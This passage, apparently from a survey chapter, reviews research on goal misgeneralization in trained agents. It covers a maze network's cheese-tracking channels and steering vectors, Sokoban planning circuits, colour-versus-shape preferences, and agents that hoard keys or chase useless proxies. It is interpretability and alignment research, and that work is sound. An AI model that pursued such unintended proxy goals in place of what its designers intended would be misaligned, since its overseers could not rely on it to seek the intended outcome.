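*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to one agent. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, text versions of grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. Because the model was told its goal, unlike the agents in the Procgen cases, the study examines how it pursues a goal rather than which goal its training produced.

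The model chose the optimal move 97.3% of the time on small grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Walls made a bigger difference than grid size did. Every move was optimal on grids without internal walls, but only 66.6% were in full mazes without loops. The results on open grids are little evidence of planning, since an agent that simply stepped towards the goal would have done just as well.

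To check for location bias, Arghal and colleagues then mirrored the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affects the difficulty, but an agent that tended to move right or towards one corner should do worse on some versions than on others. They found no significant differences between versions.

The model did less well with useless objects. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their instructions also explained how keys open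 doors, which may have made the key seem relevant. Either way, the model had a stated goal but could still be distracted by a cue, much like the Keys and Chests agent.

For the internal half of the study, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activity. From the model's activity just before it began reasoning, the best kind of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It located the agent and the goal only roughly, though its best guess was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, and it was less accurate at identifying walls.

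Arghal and colleagues treat this decoded map as the model's beliefs about the grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves made sense on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. This method helps separate an agent's goals from its beliefs, which is hard to do from behaviour alone.

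The numbers are less impressive than they look, though. The real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, at about 87%, and most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. In open space, two of the four directions are often optimal, so a mistaken move will quite often fit a mistaken map by chance. Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their method, which reduces a blurred position to a single square. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the decoded map the model uses.

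They also tried to read the model's plans. A decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activity after it, against 25% for guessing. Using the earlier activity, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand tries, but paths often continue in the same direction, so a fairer baseline would be higher.

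The causal test was the least successful. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of grids that differed only in where the agent or the goal was, and copied its activity from one run into the other. If the copied layer held the target, the model's move should have changed to suit the other grid. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always did, but that is close to showing the model the other grid. The goal's position can be read from this model's activity, but nobody has yet found a signal through which it affects the choice of move. Edits to the maze network, by contrast, could partly redirect the mouse.

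## Whether the maze network represents a target

Watching the mouse run isn't enough to establish the last mark of a goal, an internal target, so Mini and colleagues looked for one inside the maze network. They found a good candidate for a representation of the cheese, but much less evidence that it represents the top-right corner, the target that makes this network a case of goal misgeneralization.

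They focused on a layer about halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768 activations per frame. Each grid keeps the layout of the frame, so an activation in the top left of a channel reflects the top left of the frame. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares across.

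### Eleven channels follow the cheese

In channel 55, the activations are usually around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere, so a picture of this channel alone is enough to find the cheese. When the researchers moved the cheese to the left, the patch of positive activations moved left too. They inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese like this. Positions were much harder to read in the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, where linear probes, the simplest kind, identified only 39.1% of squares correctly.

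A readable signal may still have no influence on behaviour, as with the coin feature in the 2020 CoinRun network. Mini and colleagues tested for influence by resampling, which works as follows:

1. Show the network a second maze and record the activations of the eleven channels.
2. Show it the original maze, but overwrite those eleven channels with the recorded numbers.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and compare the resulting action probabilities with the normal ones.

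If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The gap is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, though the 11% shows that the channels also carry other information. Moving the cheese shouldn't always change the decision, so 40% is less of a shortfall than it may seem. The mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the corner, and it mostly ignored false cheese far from the corner too. When the recorded activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

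A second measurement is less impressive. For 30 mazes, the team averaged how much the swap changed the action probabilities over every open square. They repeated the measurement, swapping eleven channels picked at random from the rest, channel 55 alone, and one other random channel.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
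| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52, picked at random | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Only the channels that follow the cheese have a clearly larger effect when the cheese moves. But most of their effect, 0.88 points out of 1.26, appears even when the cheese stays where it was. That 0.88 would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, but it is higher than the figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues concede that these results are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they happened to pick channels that strongly influence behaviour in general.

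The small size of all these percentages matters less, because most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide. If a swap completely reversed the choice at one square in a hundred and changed nothing else, the average change would be 1%, but the mouse could end up somewhere very different. The test at decision squares deserves more weight because corridor squares don't dilute its result.

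### Moving the target with one activation

Resampling replaces thousands of activations at once, but Mini and colleagues also tried changing just one. They picked a spot in the maze and set the matching activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the cheese.

This retargeting is the most striking result in the study. It required no retraining and changed only one activation out of 32,768. But it didn't always work. The mouse was hard to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

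To measure this, the team removed the cheese from each maze and aimed the mouse at every open square in turn. Only one direct route leads to each square, and they scored it by

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the t steps. The score is a geometric mean, so long routes don't score lower merely for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

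These scores make steering sound more reliable than it is. Over a route of ten steps, a score of 0.647 means a probability of 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, of reaching the target without a wrong or wasted move. A score of 0.695 gives 2.6%. The mouse can still arrive after a few wasted moves, and some squares score much better than average, so steering works better in practice than these percentages suggest. When a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to particular corners of the largest mazes, one member guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, by editing around eleven activations.

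Retargeting raised the score of the targeted squares at every distance from the route to the corner. But real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also registers the cheese in ways they did not find.

The failures follow the same pattern as the mouse's choices about real cheese. Editing an activation therefore seems to have much the same effect as putting cheese in the picture, with the rest of the network responding as it usually does to cheese.

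### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's other method was to change all the activations in the layer together. They computed a *cheese vector* for a maze by running the network twice with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without it, and subtracting:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this fixed list of 32,768 numbers from the network's activations at every step of a run. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

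Adding the cheese vector, however, did almost nothing. This surprised the team, which had first thought that the vector might represent a general desire for cheese, so adding it should make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network. On this account, adding the vector only signals cheese at a place where the network already detects it.

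The evidence mostly supports him. In several mazes, the mouse behaved the same way whether the researchers subtracted the vector or removed the cheese, though in at least one maze it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another with quite different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. A general desire for cheese would not depend so closely on the cheese's location.

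The network's design makes this result less surprising. Each convolutional layer spreads information a short distance, so by this layer the cheese has affected only the activations around it. If the mouse's current and starting squares are both far enough from the cheese, subtracting the vector leaves exactly the activations that the network would have computed without the cheese.

Turner went looking for a second vector after a colleague pointed out that one example was thin evidence for a general technique. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when an open path reaches the extreme corner of the frame. Turner edited a maze to open such a path, and computed

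top-right vector = activations with the path − activations without it

Turner gave his first attempt a 30% chance of working, and it worked. With the top-right vector added, the mouse went all the way to the corner in mazes where it would normally have stopped short. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects together. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner writes that he does not know why.

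| | Adding it | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | Hardly any effect | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right vector | The mouse goes to the corner more often | Hardly any effect |

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that adding the top-right vector raises this priority. That would not explain why subtracting the vector does not lower that priority.

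Grietzer's idea about the cheese may explain both rows of the table. An ordinary maze already contains cheese, so an edit can hide it, but adding the appearance of cheese has no further effect. An ordinary maze often has no open path to the extreme corner, so an edit can make one appear, but there is no path to hide. In both cases, the vector would change what the network registers in the picture without changing its preferences.

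One of Turner's failures fits this conjecture. He took a top-right vector from a three-by-three maze and added it in a much larger maze, and the mouse went to the middle. The game draws small mazes in the centre of the frame and fills the rest with wall, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze is near the centre of the picture. The vector seems to have encoded that position. A general desire to go to the top right would have sent the mouse to the top right of the large maze.

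Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other maze networks Langosco and colleagues had trained. Judging by eye, he found that it worked on every network that detours for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with cheese in a two-by-two block. The original Maze I agent, trained with the cheese always on the same square, never detours for it, so the vector had nothing to suppress. So neither the evidence for a represented target nor the behavioural evidence for competing goals covers that agent.

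### Belief or motive?

A reader of the forum post by Mini and colleagues asked why they called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The channel might just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, which should change when the cheese moves.

This objection is serious because retargeting can't show whether a channel represents a target or only the cheese's location. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would also need to register where the cheese is, perhaps in a channel just like channel 55, and a false signal there would make it run away from the false location. Whether the mouse approaches the cheese or flees from it depends on what the later layers do with the signal.

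The limited spread of information supports the idea of a reader in the later layers. By this layer, a point in the middle of the frame can have influenced only 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, and a point in the corner only 25. Each activation therefore depends on a region that extends about eight maze squares in each direction. If the mouse is further than that from the cheese, the activation at the cheese can't reflect where the mouse is, let alone whether the mouse should go to the cheese. The network must determine that in its later layers.

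One member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position. On this view, changing the network's representation of where the cheese is counts as redirecting the mouse's motivation. He also argued that every motive must ultimately consist of parts that aren't motives, so anyone who examines one part alone can object that it only represents where the cheese is.

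Another reply was that the eleven channels do not all work alike. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to steer the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The team took this to mean that each channel starts a slightly different computation that encourages cheese-seeking under particular conditions. If so, the channels do more than encode the same location repeatedly, though the differences between them would still come from how later layers use them.

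The reader accepted that motives reduce to simpler operations but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond unpredictably to a false belief, and it is hard to say which false belief would make it, for example, pet all the cats it can find. The team member agreed and said he was more interested in how motivations form than in controlling advanced systems this way.

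The reader seems right about the channels, and the team seems right about the network as a whole. The eleven channels mark where the cheese is, and later layers often move the mouse there by a workable route. Together they form a target in a meaningful sense, since changing the marked location can change where the mouse goes. But the channels mark the cheese whether or not the mouse heads for it, so they identify one possible destination. Mini and colleagues found no signal for the destination the mouse has chosen.

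### Channel 121 and the direction "up"

In a follow-up project, another researcher started from the other end of the network. He built two mazes that differed in the position of a single piece of wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. He then looked for the channels whose activations differed most between the two mazes.

When the sum of channel 121's activations in the last convolutional layer is high, the path to the cheese usually leads up. The cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so its position alone can't explain the difference in activation. By this layer, then, the network has used the walls to compute something about the route. Channel 73 has almost the same relationship with going right, and channel 21 with going down or left.

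The researcher compared 1,000 mazes that had the cheese in the usual top-right block with 1,000 that had it elsewhere. In the first group, a sum above 30 meant almost certainly that the cheese was up. In the second group it was a much worse guide to the cheese, but the mouse still went up in about 95% of the cases with a high sum, usually along the way to the corner. The channel is thus closely tied to the move "up" in both groups, but it points to the cheese reliably only in mazes like those in training. (The mouse also tended to be closer to the cheese in the first group, and he did not control for this.)

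He then tested whether the channel was making the mouse miss the cheese. He made 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and ran the mouse through them with the channel working normally and with its activations set to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 40% of mazes with the channel working and in 52% with it zeroed.

With 1,000 mazes, a rise of 12 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so the channel influences where the mouse goes. The rise is weaker evidence that the channel is a source of goal misgeneralization, because the cheese was at the bottom of every maze. Weakening any tendency to go up should have helped, even one unrelated to the corner. A fairer test would include mazes where the cheese is up and the corner is not. If silencing the channel made the mouse worse at finding the cheese there, the channel would just be part of how the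 network moves up.

The project's explanation is that many components each push towards a particular move. Some push along the path to the cheese, others along the path to the corner, and the final layers add up the pushes. A reader remarked that this is more or less shard theory, and the researcher agreed. The explanation also fits a collection of habits, because a push towards "up" doesn't represent a location. The effect doesn't depend on only a handful of channels. When the researcher silenced the 16 channels that seemed most important in his original pair of mazes, the mouse's behaviour changed a good deal, but it still went to the cheese.

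### Single mazes built by hand

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a network from the same family on hand-made mazes. In one maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of more than 80%. That could be a habit of going up or an attempt to reach the top-right corner, so they built a maze in which the path to that corner began with a step to the left. The mouse moved left with a probability of 96%.

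This test counts against a simple preference for up or right. In a maze where the cheese and the corner were equally close, the mouse went towards the corner first, so they also asked whether it might treat the corner as a stage on the way to the cheese. If so, it should head for the cheese once it is there. When they placed it in the corner, it had about a 51% probability of moving down and less than a 10% probability of moving left, towards the cheese.

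Each of these results comes from one maze, with no statistics on how typical it is. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse's choices vary greatly with the layout, so Trim and Grayston provide useful illustrations but little evidence of what the network generally does.

They also relied on saliency maps, which resemble attribution maps but show what affects the choice of move. In the maze where the cheese was equally close, the map highlighted the area near the cheese even though the mouse moved away from it. A highlighted object evidently affects the choice, but it isn't necessarily the target.

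Their most interesting observation is that, in an early layer, the signal for the mouse seemed to spread along the corridors, with something like "mouse goes right" extending down one path and "mouse goes up" along another. They compare this to a flood fill, a procedure that explores a maze by spreading outwards from a starting point. A flood fill would be a natural way for the network to find routes, but they call the patterns fuzzy and did not test whether the mouse's moves depend on them.

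### A network with a traceable plan

Two studies of another game, Sokoban, provide stronger evidence of planning. The player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small room but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how boxes move.

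Unlike the maze network, this one has memory. It also runs its three main layers three times before each move, so it can revise its calculations. Earlier researchers had found that it plays better with extra time to compute, as a planner would, but a complicated set of habits might too. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its moves.

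Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted far more accurately from the network's internal activity than from the raw board. Their combined predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first extended a promising path, then abandoned it when it turned out to be blocked and built a longer one. The researchers could make the network carry out a different plan by editing these internal paths.

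Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found that the plan is visible in individual channels, without probes. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The network builds its plan in roughly this way:

1. The first layers mark short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
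2. The network's weights extend these stretches one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The team tested this account by intervening on the network. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movements changed the move as intended 86.3% of the time. When the researchers cut the connections behind the fourth step, the network kept two equally good paths active instead of settling on one. They found the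 same main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The network constructs and compares possible paths, so the claim is reasonable if a mesa-optimizer is any trained network with such an internal search. The network plans to put boxes on targets, as its designers wanted, so it is not an example of a harmful wrong goal. The one mismatch they report is mild. Training penalized every step, but the path channels do not record the length of a plan. The network tends to choose short paths only because they connect first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths.

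The maze network's eleven cheese-tracking channels closely resemble eight channels that Taufeeque and colleagues did not count as part of the plan. Those eight mostly mark where the targets are, and some mark the boxes or the player. The cheese-tracking channels likewise provide information that a plan would need, but they are not themselves a plan.

### The missing route and the missing corner

Nobody has found the equivalent of path channels in the maze network. Channels halfway through the network track the cheese's location, and by the last convolutional layer there are signals for which way to go. Some computation between these points must take the walls into account, but none of these studies explains how it works. Mini and colleagues say they do not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the cheese-tracking channels.

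Because of this gap, quite different mechanisms remain possible. The network might compare complete routes to the cheese and the corner. It might spread a signal outwards from the mouse, as the flood-fill observation suggests, or eliminate dead ends until one route remains. One member of the team doubted that a network of this type could learn an explicit search algorithm, because search is awkward to build from convolutional layers. The Sokoban network shows that such layers can implement search when the network runs them repeatedly and has memory, but the maze network does not run its layers repeatedly and has no memory.

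Researchers could look directly for a planned route by testing whether any activations in the later layers mark the squares the mouse is about to cross. If editing those marks sent the mouse along a different path to the same cheese, that would be evidence of a plan. Retargeting can't provide that evidence because it moves only the end point.

The lack of evidence about the corner is a bigger gap for the debate over goal misgeneralization. The eleven channels track the cheese, which is what the designers wanted the mouse to seek. Mini and colleagues report no channels that track the corner. The top-right vector influences the unintended behaviour, but it may work by making an open path appear in the picture. A fixed tendency in the network's weights may be enough to move the mouse up and to the right without any channels that track the corner.

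Small mazes are padded, so the position of the maze's top-right corner in the frame depends on the maze's size. This makes it possible to test whether the network represents the corner as a destination. If it does, some of its activations should follow the corner as maze size changes, and editing them should change where the mouse ends up when there is no cheese.

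## Whether the preferences are coherent and survive retraining

In Maze II, the agent trained to reach a yellow line seemed to prefer colour to shape. When Langosco and colleagues offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The obvious interpretation is that the agent had learned to seek yellow things more than lines.

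If that preference is part of a goal, the agent should also choose consistently between other pairs of objects. If the preference comes from the reward and the training levels, a second agent trained the same way should share it. Later researchers tested both predictions and got mixed results.

### A thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of Maze II and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Starting from the original code, they reproduced the original result, but they noticed that shrinking the image for the agent could erase the objects. The game draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, so a square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about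 half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, they took up between one and four coloured pixels.

This alone would make an agent reach the gem first more often. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently, it sees only the gem in 40% of levels (0.8 × 0.5) and only the line in 10%, so it would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. This is well below 89%, so the original agent probably did favour the gem, but less strongly than that figure suggests. An object of one to four pixels also has hardly any shape for a network to learn.

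Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built mazes of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours so that their shapes stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. A trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Agents sometimes step on one object on the way to the other. In a test with an invisible object, this happened about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counts as a full preference for it.

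They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of these agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but were just as skilful. This mostly agrees with Langosco and colleagues, who reported that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across seeds.

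The agreement disappeared when Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the red line to a green one. Many of the 100 agents now went for the line while others still went for the gem, although all had learned the same task from the same reward. Most kept their skill. Agents from different seeds can therefore agree on one unfamiliar choice and disagree on another, so a single test can make their preferences look more uniform than they are.

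### Three numbers for each pixel

The likely explanation is the way the image reaches the network. Each pixel arrives as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the network receives three separate grids, or colour channels. Yellow is red and green together:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
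| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, the yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels. An agent can find the line using either channel and earn the same reward, so chance may decide which one it learns to use.

Suppose an agent relies only on the green channel. A red line has a green value of 0, the same as the background, so the agent can't see it and goes to the gem. A green line, however, looks exactly like the yellow line from training. The gem is just as bright but has the wrong shape, so the agent probably goes to the line. An agent that relies only on the red channel should do the opposite in both tests:

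| Choice | Agent using the green channel | Agent using the red channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Gem | Red line |
| Yellow gem or green line | Green line | Gem |
| Red line or green line | Green line | Red line |

An observer who ran only the first test would conclude that the green-channel agent prefers colour to shape. The second test would suggest the reverse, although the agent detects objects in the same way in both. In the first test, the agent sees only one object, so it is not rejecting the red line, and its apparent preference is partly a result of what it can perceive.

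Some agents may use both channels. If an agent added the two, a yellow gem would be twice as bright as a red or green line, and the agent would choose the gem in both tests. This behavior would be closer to a real preference for yellow.

In the first experiment, the mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this made some channels more useful than others, which would explain why so few agents chose the red line. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results with red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between the two, about as many of these agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

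### What colour channels don't explain

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this pattern, but it was weaker than they had expected. The first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to look for lines, with a weaker preference for green.

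Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no other channel to use. But when these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went for each. An agent that used only the red channel should have chosen the yellow line, which looks identical to the training target in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why this happened. One possibility is that training on a red target does little to determine how a network responds to green, so the green in a yellow line attracts some agents and repels others.

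They also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Each test used 1,000 levels, so chance in sampling levels can't explain a strong preference. Another agent did worse than moving at random when both lines used a single colour channel, and a third had no colour preference but was skilful in every test.

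One agent's preferences appeared to be circular. It preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but the choices were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the circle to chance. Most of the odd agents on their list have unusual but consistent preferences.

All of these tests used the simplified mazes. They show that a colour channel can produce the choice seen in Maze II, and that this choice alone is poor evidence of a general preference for colour. They don't identify the channels the original agent used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek claim only that colour encoding explains part of the behaviour, which seems right given the results they couldn't explain.

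### Keys first, or only keys?

It is unclear which preference the agent in Keys and Chests has. Langosco and colleagues interpret it as collecting keys and sometimes visiting chests, while adamShimi interprets it as collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. These preferences sound similar but have different consequences for the reward.

Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests, and a test level has six keys and three chests. An agent that gathers every key and then opens chests until it runs out of keys or chests will open three chests in each level, which is the maximum possible. In the test level it wastes time collecting three keys it can't use, but with the discount factor of 0.999, arriving 30 steps late reduces the value of a reward by only about 3%.

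If adamShimi's reading is right, the agent would collect useless keys but still do nearly as well as a perfect player, as long as it did not run out of time. It would hardly meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires low reward in the test. The agent might leave chests unopened and lose a lot of reward if Langosco and colleagues' reading is right.

They did find much lower average reward on the test levels than on the training levels. This favours their reading if a perfect player could earn about the same on both kinds of level, but the ratios of keys to chests don't guarantee that. The simplest check would be to watch what the agent does after it picks up the last key. Under the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi asked whether it then opens all the chests, but nobody answered. In another online discussion of the idea, a commenter proposed comparing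 the trained agent with two scripted ones, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible. That would be a better test than describing the behaviour in words.

The training levels rule out a pure desire for keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* separates levels that can expose a proxy from levels that can't. A level can expose a proxy if some policy scores perfectly on the proxy but badly on the true goal. An agent that collected every key and never opened a chest would score perfectly on "collect keys" but earn nothing, even in the training levels. Training therefore discouraged this policy, so whatever the agent learned had to include opening chests.

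Neither a goal of owning keys nor a goal of opening chests explains the runs in which the agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, since it had already collected them. If the agent is drawn to anything that looks like a key, that would explain both these runs and the hoarding. This attraction may have done little harm in training, where chests were plentiful. The agent could spend its keys quickly, so the display would seldom have shown many at once. In the test levels, it could collect more keys than it could ever use, which filled the corner of the screen with pictures of keys.

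### The blue key comes first

In 2026, a researcher studied what determines the targets of the Heist network mentioned earlier. In Heist, an agent has to collect up to three keys and open the matching locks, always in the order blue, green, red, before it can reach a gem. The researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one key or the gem in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

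This resembles the hoarding in Keys and Chests. In training levels with locks, the agent had to collect the blue key, and it kept doing so when the key had no use. Training had rewarded collecting the key first so consistently that the agent never needed to learn why that order mattered.

The researcher then changed the agent's target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. With 4.8 added to one of the later layers, the agent went for the green key first 94% of the time. With 5.8 subtracted, it went for the red key first in 52% of runs. It could still find its way through the maze.

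The proposed explanation is based on how activations change during a normal run. Large negative values mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a run. Adding a constant may therefore make the start of a run look like a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This does not explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key, which the researcher is also unsure about. In an earlier layer, *adding* 0.3 was enough to make the red key the agent's first target 75% of the time, so the size and direction of a useful shift are hard to predict.

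A second experiment gives better evidence about the mechanism. The researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. When the researcher moved the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever was in them. The signal seems to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects. In the maze network, by contrast, certain channels tracked the cheese.

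These results tell us little directly about the original Keys and Chests agent. The Heist network is much smaller, and most of the measurements come from a single point in its training. Each key in Heist also opens its own lock in a fixed order, whereas any key in Keys and Chests opens any chest, so the original agent had no order to learn. Still, the results show that a network can keep pursuing a step towards its reward after the step has become useless, and that a researcher can test for this by removing the locks.

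The Heist agent's preference is also easier to explain than the mixed goals that Dorn and colleagues found, because in the test the agent usually follows the order it needed in training.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence that such preferences are orderly. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents, for a total of 108.

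They tested every agent on pairs of objects it had not trained on together. There were 24 possible objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach, which gave 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran an agent through 100 mazes and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could easily have been erratic.

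To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the probability that the agent picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

Suppose that a red cross scores 300 and a blue cross scores 100. The difference is 200, so the agent should choose the red cross with probability

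1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76

Now suppose that a blue ring scores −100. The agent should choose the blue cross over the ring 76% of the time too, because the difference is again 200. It should choose the red cross over the ring

1 / (1 + 10^(−1)) ≈ 0.91

or 91% of the time. The third figure follows from the other two, which is what makes the model testable. If the agent actually chose the ring half the time when the alternative was a red cross, no set of scores could fit all three pairs.

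A score of zero stands for reaching neither object, so the ring's negative score means the agent would more often let the time run out than go to the ring.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, where guessing would be right half the time. This figure is an average over a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It also leaves out pairs in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. Excluding these near-ties is reasonable, since they show no clear preference to predict, but it makes the task easier.

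This is strong evidence that the agents' choices are orderly, but much weaker evidence that the agents have goals. An agent that headed for whichever object produced the strongest signal in its network would also have a consistent ranking, as would the green-channel agent in Maze II. Consistent trade-offs are better evidence of a goal, but these tests don't measure them because they average over mazes with the objects in random places. They don't show whether an agent would walk past a nearby blue ring to get to a distant red cross, or how far it would go.

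The preferences also depend on the objects' appearance. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. One agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while another trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. A designer who wanted either agent to reach "red objects" or "diamonds" would have had no reason to expect these preferences.

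The general preference for shape seems to contradict Maze II, but the agents in the two experiments could see different amounts of detail. Brown and Young drew each maze square at 16 by 16 pixels, large enough to show a shape clearly, while many objects in the original Maze II were little more than coloured dots. Brown and Young also used a different kind of network, and they relate the preference for shape to earlier findings about convolutional networks. These differences suggest that neither result shows a general rule about what agents prefer.

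### Earlier targets leave a trace

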